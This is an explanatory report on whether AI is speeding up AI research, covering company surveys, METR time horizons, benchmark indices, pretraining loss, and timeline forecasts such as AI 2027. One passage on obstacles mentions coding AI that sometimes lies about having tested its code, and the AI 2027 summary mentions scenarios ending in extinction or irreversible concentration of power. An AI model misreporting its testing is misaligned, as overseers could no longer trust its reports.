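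In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. Giving each researcher an engineer would double a team's size, so this result seems to imply a higher value for agents than the answers to the headcount question do. Small changes in wording evidently have a large effect on the answers.

### The companies' interest in the figures

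AI companies have reasons to prefer both high and low estimates of how much AI speeds up their research. Signs of rapid acceleration may attract investors, and Anthropic published its records in a year when it was preparing to go public. But too much acceleration can require a company to take stronger precautions under its own safety framework. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it.

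Outside reviewers can see much more than the public, but they may not be free to share it. Infobae reports that when METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research, the company removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, calling the details commercially sensitive and warning that they could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is a serious one for anyone worried that AI research is moving too fast, but the cuts leave readers dependent on METR's judgement.

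Both companies want more disclosure. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its own employees'. OpenAI thinks companies should have to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. For their results to be comparable, companies would also have to agree on what counts as a task, when an agent has finished one, and who decides.

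## Whether AI progress has measurably sped up

Agents can finish more tasks each month without the company's next model being better or arriving sooner. Researchers mostly use three measures to tell whether AI itself is improving faster: the length of task a model can complete, its combined score on many benchmarks, and how well it predicts text. All three show a speed-up, but its size differs between them, and none of them shows the cause.

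### The length of task a model can complete

To find a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and 3 hours for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

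METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for more recent models at about 3.5 months. The doubling time in Tadepalli's model is 131 days, or about 4.3 months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and about 10-fold if it doubles every 3.5 months. The pace is twice as fast in the second case because the horizon doubles twice as often, even though the yearly growth factor is about three times as large.

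The newest models are the hardest to measure. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which was double that of the leading model from two months before, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon precisely, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest it had. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months might be a statistical artefact. Mythos Preview's later result had the same problem.

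A 50% success rate is also a low standard for real work. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's tasks are also ones a computer can score, which favours the models. In a related test described in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic checks.

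The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's records of real work show much shorter horizons than METR's chart, and much slower growth. The evidence for shorter horizons is stronger than the evidence for slower growth. OpenAI's agents succeeded on just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50% horizon on real research work was probably around two hours. But they did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks that month than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Unless researchers had started delegating easier work, the length of task agents could complete at a modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam's comparison uses an 80% success rate, at which growth was slower.

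### Combined benchmark scores

A benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by estimating the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models together, which puts old and new models on one scale.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, it reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten that trend with a record 174, and that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had put Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, at 154. If the scale has not changed, the difference is a gain of 20 points in a year, or 1.4 times the trend. Given the margin of error on Gemini's score alone, the gain could be from 16 to 22 points.

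Growth in the index's best score had already sped up once. It was almost twice as fast in the roughly two years after April 2024 as in the two years before.

Some companies compute their own versions, which can include models the public has not seen. OpenAI's version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is the main public evidence for METR's conclusion that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

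Unreleased models affected that result. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. The company's estimate, published with Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's was higher because it included newer models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. Outsiders may therefore learn of an acceleration months after the company does.

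### How well a model predicts text

Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They then test it on text that they kept out of the training data. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does:

loss = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* tests models on the company's own code and reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

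METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

But progress on this measure was unusually slow in the earlier period. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a lot in that time, mainly because the company trained them to reason at length before answering, which does not reduce pretraining loss. So part of the sevenfold change comes from OpenAI making gains in pretraining again after years of gains elsewhere.

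The measurements may also be flawed. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new tokens are longer and the published figures do not correct for this, the figures understate the earlier progress and make the recent change look bigger. Ord suspects that the shape of the whole graph could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges that OpenAI had little test data.

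### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its research as a whole, and rated the risk from such a speed-up as low for now. The assessment appeared in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, and drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to contribute to about 88% of changes, according to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

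Google DeepMind's internal index, which combines 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April 2026, 30% faster than the previous rate of 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

In late November, by contrast, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the faster releases and better performance of the Gemini 4 models to advances in recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

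The two statements may be compatible. A 30% speed-up might be real even if a company could not distinguish it from chance in October, and it would match the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. Kavukcuoglu was discussing four models, three of which came out after the October report, and he may have used "recursive self-improvement" loosely, to include help that hardly changes the overall pace.

The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements and Kavukcuoglu gave none. He also told his interviewer that much of the improvement came from bets made six or seven months earlier, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. In April, agents handled only 7.5% of Google DeepMind's code changes from start to finish. Investors' worries about Alphabet's AI spending also gave Google a reason to present its research as self-accelerating.

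### From index points to a progress multiplier

The table compares each recent pace with the earlier one. The periods differ from row to row.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 to 4.3 months | 1.6 to 2 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | About 20 points in the year to November 2026 | 1.4 |
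| OpenAI's version of the index | 14 points a year (Epoch AI's figure) | 16.4 points a year | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's version of the index | Pace before October 2025 | Pace since then | 1.9 |
| Google DeepMind's internal index | 0.091 points a month | 0.118 points a month | 1.3, not significant |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Pace from 2022 through 2025 | Pace since early 2026 | About 7 |

OpenAI's ratio is 1.2 on one measure and 7 on another, so at most one can be its progress multiplier. Such a ratio equals the multiplier only if each point, or each fall of 0.01 in loss, always represents the same amount of progress.

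That is not guaranteed. If each point above 160 takes twice as much research as each point below it, a company that keeps gaining 14 points a year after passing 160 has doubled the pace of its research, but its index shows no acceleration. Scores may also rise faster than general ability, because companies train their models heavily on problems with answers that a computer can check, and benchmarks consist largely of such problems. METR gives this as a reason why its figure for Anthropic might be too high.

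The reference period matters just as much. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the pace over a period that began in March 2024, around the time the Epoch index sped up by 90%. If Anthropic's models had also sped up by 90% then, their recent pace would be 1.9 times the pace of 2024–2025 but about 3.6 times that of 2022–2024. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate its ratio.

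A steady index is also little reassurance about any particular dangerous capability, because an average can hide the abilities that matter most for safety. OpenAI observed major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once its models' loss fell below 0.8, and nobody had known in advance that they would appear at that level.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

If progress at the leading companies really is faster, the cause might be computing power, spending, training methods or help from AI, all of which changed over the same period.

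Steady growth in an input such as computing power cannot explain the speed-up by itself. If a company's computing power tripled every year both before and after progress accelerated, something else must have changed. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which removes one explanation for that company. More chips for experiments or more staff could still have contributed.

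A temporary boost from a new training method can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index of AI capabilities normally rises 14 points a year, and a new method adds 7 more points over one year. The index rises 21 points that year, 1.5 times the usual pace, and then goes back to rising 14 points a year. Something similar may have happened in 2024, when companies began to train reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around then, as companies used more reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power to reason before answering.

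The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. This suggests that the speed-up came largely from the new training. The speed-up also began well before Anthropic launched its coding agent, so help from AI agents is very unlikely to have caused it. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected the faster growth in time horizons to end once reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining in scale, leaving the long-term trend less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

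An increase in model size can produce a similar one-off jump. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two* suggested that Mythos Preview scored so well partly because it was larger than Anthropic's earlier models, and noted that Claude Opus 4.7 stayed on the old trend. Model size explains the results for 2026 as a whole less well, because Anthropic's later unreleased models strengthened the evidence of acceleration.

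Better models also earn more money, which buys more chips, and this loop doesn't require AI to do any research. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so combined growth sped up mainly because Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Record scores on the Epoch index could accelerate in the same way if a fast-improving company overtook a slower one, even if neither changed its pace.

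Published estimates of how much of the speedup comes from AI differ greatly. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI attributes most of the steep fall in its pretraining loss to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. AI's contribution may differ between the two companies, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic cut parts of METR's report.

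Even with perfect data, there might be no single correct figure for AI's share of the speedup. Suppose AI makes progress 1.5 times as fast and everything else makes it 1.33 times as fast, so that together they double the pace. Adding AI alone to the original process would produce half of that increase, but removing AI from the current process would eliminate two thirds of it. The causes also overlap, because AI agents run on chips. A Google DeepMind manager described a training team that had begun to ask for an allowance of Argon instead of raw computing power. That request could count as either compute or AI assistance.

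### Data that could separate the causes

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, uses standardised hardware, so larger computers can't explain the gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes, in 82 documented steps. Because each step is on record, METR could also classify which contributions came from people and which from AI agents.

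METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already fast version. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR roughly estimates that people spend $2,500 worth of work on each 1% gain, so $10,000 of human work would have bought about 4%. Those agents were probably not speeding up this contest much, though newer models might. A small training run also leaves out most of what a frontier company does.

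A company could run a similar check on itself by training a model every three months with its latest methods and the same amount of computing power, then publishing the loss on the same text. Any improvement would then come from better software. OpenAI's published losses don't separate out this effect, because its computing power grew while it was also learning to use that power better. To estimate how much AI contributed to the improvement, a company running this check would also have to record whether people or AI proposed and tested each change.

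Trials that withhold AI tools would give more direct evidence of cause and effect. METR's experience suggests that few developers would now agree to work without AI, but a company could instead give its newest model to randomly chosen teams two months before the rest. If those teams found more efficiency improvements with the same staff and chips, the model would be the likely reason. The trial would measure only the newest model's benefit over the previous one, and would underestimate that benefit if the other teams borrowed the first teams' discoveries. It would also have to run long enough for ideas to reach a finished model, which Kavukcuoglu says can take half a year.

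## Forecasts of when dangerous capabilities arrive

To date the arrival of a dangerous capability, a forecaster chooses one precise enough for people to agree on when it has arrived, then estimates how much progress is still needed. The forecaster converts that progress into the number of years it would take at a baseline pace, meaning the pace of some stated period. The forecaster then decides how the progress multiplier will change over time and calculates when the needed progress will be complete.

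Suppose a capability requires four more years of progress at today's pace.

| Multiplier, compared with today | Progress after one year | Progress after two years | Capability arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 1 year's worth | 2 years' worth | 4 years |
| 1.5 throughout | 1.5 | 3 | 2.7 years |
| 1.5, then 2, then 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 years |

In the last row, half a year's worth of progress remains when the third year begins. That takes two months at triple speed and would have taken three if the multiplier had stayed at 2, so the higher multiplier brings this capability forward by only a month. Later multipliers matter more for distant capabilities. One that requires ten years of progress would arrive after 4.2 years if the multiplier reached 3, and after 5.3 years if it stopped at 2.

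### Counting AI's help twice

Recent trends already include some help from AI, so a forecaster who multiplies a recent trend by AI's full effect counts that help twice. For example, if an index of AI capabilities rises 15 points a year and AI already makes progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, the pace without AI would be 10 points a year.

If the forecaster expects AI to make progress 1.5, 2 and 3 times as fast over the next three years as it would be without AI, the index should rise 15, 20 and 30 points in those years and reach the dangerous level in 2.8 years. Applying the same multipliers to the 15-point trend gives 2.2 years, which is about eight months too early.

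The AI Futures Project found a version of this error in its own model and corrected it in August 2026. The code had treated today's pace as the pace people would achieve without AI. It therefore underestimated how much effective compute had produced recent gains in ability, but it included AI's help when projecting future effective compute, so the resulting dates were too early.

The opposite mistake is to assume that extending a recent trend in a straight line accounts for research automation. The straight line includes the help AI gives researchers now but leaves out any growth in that help.

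### AI 2027 and its revisions

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast built around AI research automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record in competitions, wrote it with colleagues at the AI Futures Project. It tells a detailed story about the following few years, ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

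The story drew on two models. The first predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that could match a leading company's coding staff if the company had 30 times as many coders, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. This model extended METR's time horizon trend and accounted for AI speeding up research along the way. The second model covered the steps from there to superintelligence. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long the existing human workforce would need, then simulated how much sooner the step would come as the progress multiplier rose.

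The first model's median dates were in 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced both models with a single three-stage model. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI improves at research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI does all the research, and the model estimates how quickly the AI improves itself.

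With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Most of this delay came from better modelling, and little came from disappointing AI progress. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimated speed-up before full automation. The old model had assumed that doubling research effort would always double the growth of software efficiency, as if new ideas never became harder to find. It had also overestimated how much the AI systems of the intervening years would speed up research, partly because of a bug. Slower growth in chips and staff added a year, and including the computing power needed for experiments added another. The rest came from updated inputs.

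Several newspapers then reported that the group had moved its predictions to later dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that the articles contained substantial errors. One error was comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one. The median is usually later when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, so that comparison shows a delay even if nobody has changed their mind.

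Forecasts soon moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier and Lifland's almost two years earlier. Both had concluded that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously assumed. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

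| Date of forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, AI 2027's model | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 |
| December 2025, AI Futures Model | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026, revision | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026, revision | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier than in April |

A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an Automated Coder, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the others. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that, in a July 2026 podcast interview, Kokotajlo also gave a median of the end of 2028 for a later milestone, the full automation of AI research.

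The August revision reduced the model's reliance on the time horizon, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. The forecasters added two other methods. One extends the growth of AI companies' revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other extends coding uplift, the number of times faster engineers write software with AI, and it has a version simple enough to work through by hand:

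months until the Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is coding uplift today, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and d is the number of months in which uplift minus 1 doubles. Kokotajlo estimates u at 2, U at 20 and d at 5. Uplift minus 1, which is the gain over working without AI, must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

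All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be a little more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for every method and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before settling on his own results. The group acknowledges that it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing.

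These dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A government that restricted training, or a company that chose to wait, could delay dangerous capabilities without proving the forecast wrong.

The group has also compared AI 2027's story with events so far, and estimated that by August 2026 events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace, depending on which measures it used and how it combined them. If progress continued at 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. The group had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when the story began. The Chinese government has also not merged the country's AI projects, which it does in mid-2026 in the story.

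### A simpler model with a later date

The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published in February, Kwa reduced the problem to eight. The model extends the standard growth equation:

g = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

As before, g is the growth rate of software efficiency S, L is human research labour, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. C is computing power, and the exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labour and computing power speed up research. The new term, f, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each gets twice as many people at f = 0.5 and a hundred times as many at f = 0.99. With α at 0.2, a typical value in the model, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only about 2.5 times as fast.

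The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches 100%. Kwa also assumed that no task can substitute for another and that AI never gains superhuman research taste. Despite these deliberately cautious assumptions, AI did more than 99% of AI research and development in 2032 in the median simulation, and research output was 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035 in most simulations.

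So a forecaster can reject the most explosive parts of the AI Futures Model and still expect nearly complete automation of AI research within a decade. But Kwa built the simpler model in about 15 hours from educated guesses. It is derived from the AI Futures Model, so the two are likely to share some mistakes. Kwa also saw no practical way to test the simpler model on past data, because AI did very little research before 2025.

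### Company targets

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gave that date in autumn 2025, along with a goal of building a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal and was making strong progress towards the automated researcher. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher would be able to set its own research questions.

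OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target, with no stated probability or range. A company may choose a target to attract staff and investors or to focus its teams, and it can spend more to reach the target on time. OpenAI also decides what counts as success, and judged the intern goal by its own measurements. The planned AI researcher would work under human supervision, so OpenAI could reach its goal without the full automation that Kokotajlo's end-of-2028 date refers to.

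Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" precise enough to test, and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

### What AI researchers say

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would magnify the other risks, because it would speed up every dangerous capability at once. Seventeen worried that people and institutions would fail to keep up.

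Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven of the participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, some of them from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Field and colleagues deliberately included people with contrary views, but researchers who find the subject silly probably declined more often. The figure of 20 out of 25 is therefore evidence that some people who know the field are seriously concerned, but it is a poor measure of how common that concern is.

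The participants mostly expected the same path, with AI getting better at coding, then at mathematics, then at developing AI. They disagreed about how hard the last stretch would be. Those at leading companies tended to see a clear route made up of small improvements, while academics more often expected to need new breakthroughs. Sixteen interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth, with computing power the most common constraint. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. (This seems to be the survey that Semafor reported, so the two should not count as separate evidence.)

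Participants offered several explanations for this divide. Company researchers said they had seen sceptical predictions fail while working inside the companies, but they noted that firm believers in rapid progress are more likely to take jobs there. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have a reason to impress investors. One PhD student said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk looking like cranks.

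Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. If they are right, a capability could exist for months before outsiders see it, so a forecast of its public release would date the danger too late.

Survey forecasts also depend heavily on wording. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The difference between the two milestones is unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap.

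### A pilot forecast of acceleration

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked more exact questions in a pilot study with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in general forecasting. The participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be a progress multiplier of 3 relative to that six-year period.

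The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When the participants then assumed that AI had done better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5%. A high score on a set of day-long research tasks would not have changed the participants' views much, because many already expected AI to achieve it by 2027. Both groups thought that faster growth in physical computing power was unlikely and that acceleration would most likely come from improvements made after a model's main training.

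The study also produced one of the few forecasts linking faster research to specific harms. Participants estimated the probability of disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and of extreme changes in world energy use. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for every such event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when told to assume a threefold acceleration, so they remained far apart.

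The unconditional estimates already include some speed-up, since each participant gave it some probability. Comparing them with the conditional estimates shows how much the participants thought acceleration would change the risk. They agreed fairly well on the proportional change but disagreed enormously about the baseline risk. Many experts assumed that a threefold acceleration meant human-level AI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the damage.

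The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also predate the 2026 evidence. They cannot be compared directly with METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled, because that finding uses a reference period with faster progress.

### From research automation to cyber and biological dangers

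The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model estimate when AI research will be automated, but not when an AI system could carry out a major cyberattack alone or help an amateur make a biological weapon. The AI Futures Model does include milestones for general ability, but its makers describe the conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

When a particular danger arrives depends on how much of the remaining progress research automation would speed up. For offensive hacking, it may speed up most of it, because AI can often test its attempts on a computer. Biology depends more on laboratory results. Suppose a biological capability needs two years of progress in AI models, followed by two years of laboratory feedback that AI cannot speed up. If automation makes AI progress 1.5 times as fast in the first year and twice as fast after that, the first part takes 1.25 years and the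 capability arrives after 3.25 years. A purely digital capability that needed the same four years of progress would arrive after about 2.25 years.

In this example, the speed-up brings the digital danger forward by 21 months and the biological one by 9. Applying one multiplier to every danger would make the biological date too early. But if AI found a way to manage with fewer laboratory results, the biological danger would arrive even sooner.

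### The case for later dates

Many sceptics accept that AI will improve quickly but doubt that organisations will adopt the improvements as quickly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may keep employing human researchers even after AI can do the same work for the same cost, because new methods spread slowly or rules require human involvement. They think political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow deployment.

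Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that AI will suddenly transform hospitals, courts or factories. It is a weaker reason to doubt sudden change at AI companies, whose researchers build the tools, know how to use them and already run several agents at once. Most dangerous capabilities also do not have to spread through the economy before they can do harm, since one attacker with one capable model may be enough. Slow adoption could even raise the risk, because a hospital that takes three years to install AI-based defences remains exposed for longer.

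A harder objection is that impressive demonstrations tend to be much further from dependable products than they look. According to FutureSearch, when a podcast host asked the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy what was holding back coding agents, he answered, "Actually making it work". One member of the AI Futures Project suggests that unreliable judgement and poor alignment with what people want could become the main obstacle to replacing programmers. A company would be unlikely to replace its engineers with AI that wrote excellent code but sometimes lied about testing it. The forecaster adds that such problems have already limited coding uplift, so the trend should reflect them, but that the trend could slow if reliability improves more slowly than technical skill.

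Sceptics also argue that inputs cannot grow at today's rates for long. Cunningham and colleagues expect that shortages of electricity or capital, or slow growth of the wider economy, may eventually limit the growth of computing power. Data could also run short, which is one reason Lifland's personal forecasts are later than his model's. Kwa's model already includes a slowdown in hardware growth after 2029 and still reaches 99% automation in 2032. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

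Kokotajlo doubts that such a barrier exists, because AI has overcome each supposed barrier within a couple of years. He considers inefficient learning from data the most plausible remaining one, but thinks it matters less for AI research, where companies can generate huge amounts of data. That record is good evidence against a permanent barrier, but weaker evidence about when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Optimists have also been wrong, as when the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010.

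AI 2027 predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred, while the larger panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted slower progress. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the very hard programming problems in a test set in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so the miss is less dramatic than it sounds. But the institute had also found that forecasts underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

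### Which assumption moves the date most

The forecast in the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model depends most on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Kwa found that changing this input alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo's date for its arrival moved five years later, to 2034, if the horizon grew at a constant exponential rate instead of an accelerating one. If that constant rate was a doubling every four months, the date was 2030.

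The group's simple uplift model is less sensitive, though its dates still vary by more than two years. The table shows the effect of changing one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time, with time measured from August 2026.

| Input changed | Time to the Automated Coder | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| Required uplift is 32, not 20 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, not 2 | 13 months | September 2027 |
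| Uplift today is 1.04, not 2 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months, not 5 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 10 months, not 5 | 42 months | Early 2030 |

The figure of 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound for today's uplift and comes from METR's follow-up trial with developers. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, adjusted for the unusually large jump at Mythos Preview. Staff may well overestimate their uplift, but exaggerating the gain by the same proportion each time would not change the doubling time. Repeating one survey or trial every few months would therefore be more useful for forecasting than a single very accurate estimate.

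In Kwa's model, the date depends most on how quickly ideas become harder to find and how much more effective compute AI needs to automate additional tasks. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the optimistic end of Kwa's range and about 240 million times as much at the pessimistic end. Effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year in the model, with software contributing 5-fold and hardware 2.6-fold. If that rate stayed constant, going from 50% to 99% automation would take 2.7 years in the optimistic case and 7.5 years in the pessimistic case.

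The period after the Automated Coder depends on a different input, the speed at which AI's research taste improves. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland names this speed as the biggest reason he and Kokotajlo disagree about the period. In August, Lifland put the figure at 2.3 and Kokotajlo put it at 3.

### Why the range of dates gets wider

If forecasters think a capability needs between three and six years of progress at today's pace, a speed-up that everyone knew was coming would narrow the range of plausible dates.

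| Progress missing | Arrives with no speed-up | Arrives with multipliers of 1.5, 2, then 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | After 3 years | After 1.75 years |
| 6 years | After 6 years | After 2.8 years |

The two dates are three years apart without a speed-up, and only 13 months apart if a speed-up is certain. Nobody knows whether the multiplier will rise like this, so forecasters have to allow for all four cases, which range from 1.75 to 6 years. If the cases are equally likely, the possibility of a speed-up lowers the average from 4.5 years to 3.4. It also adds earlier dates, but the late dates remain possible because the speed-up may never come.

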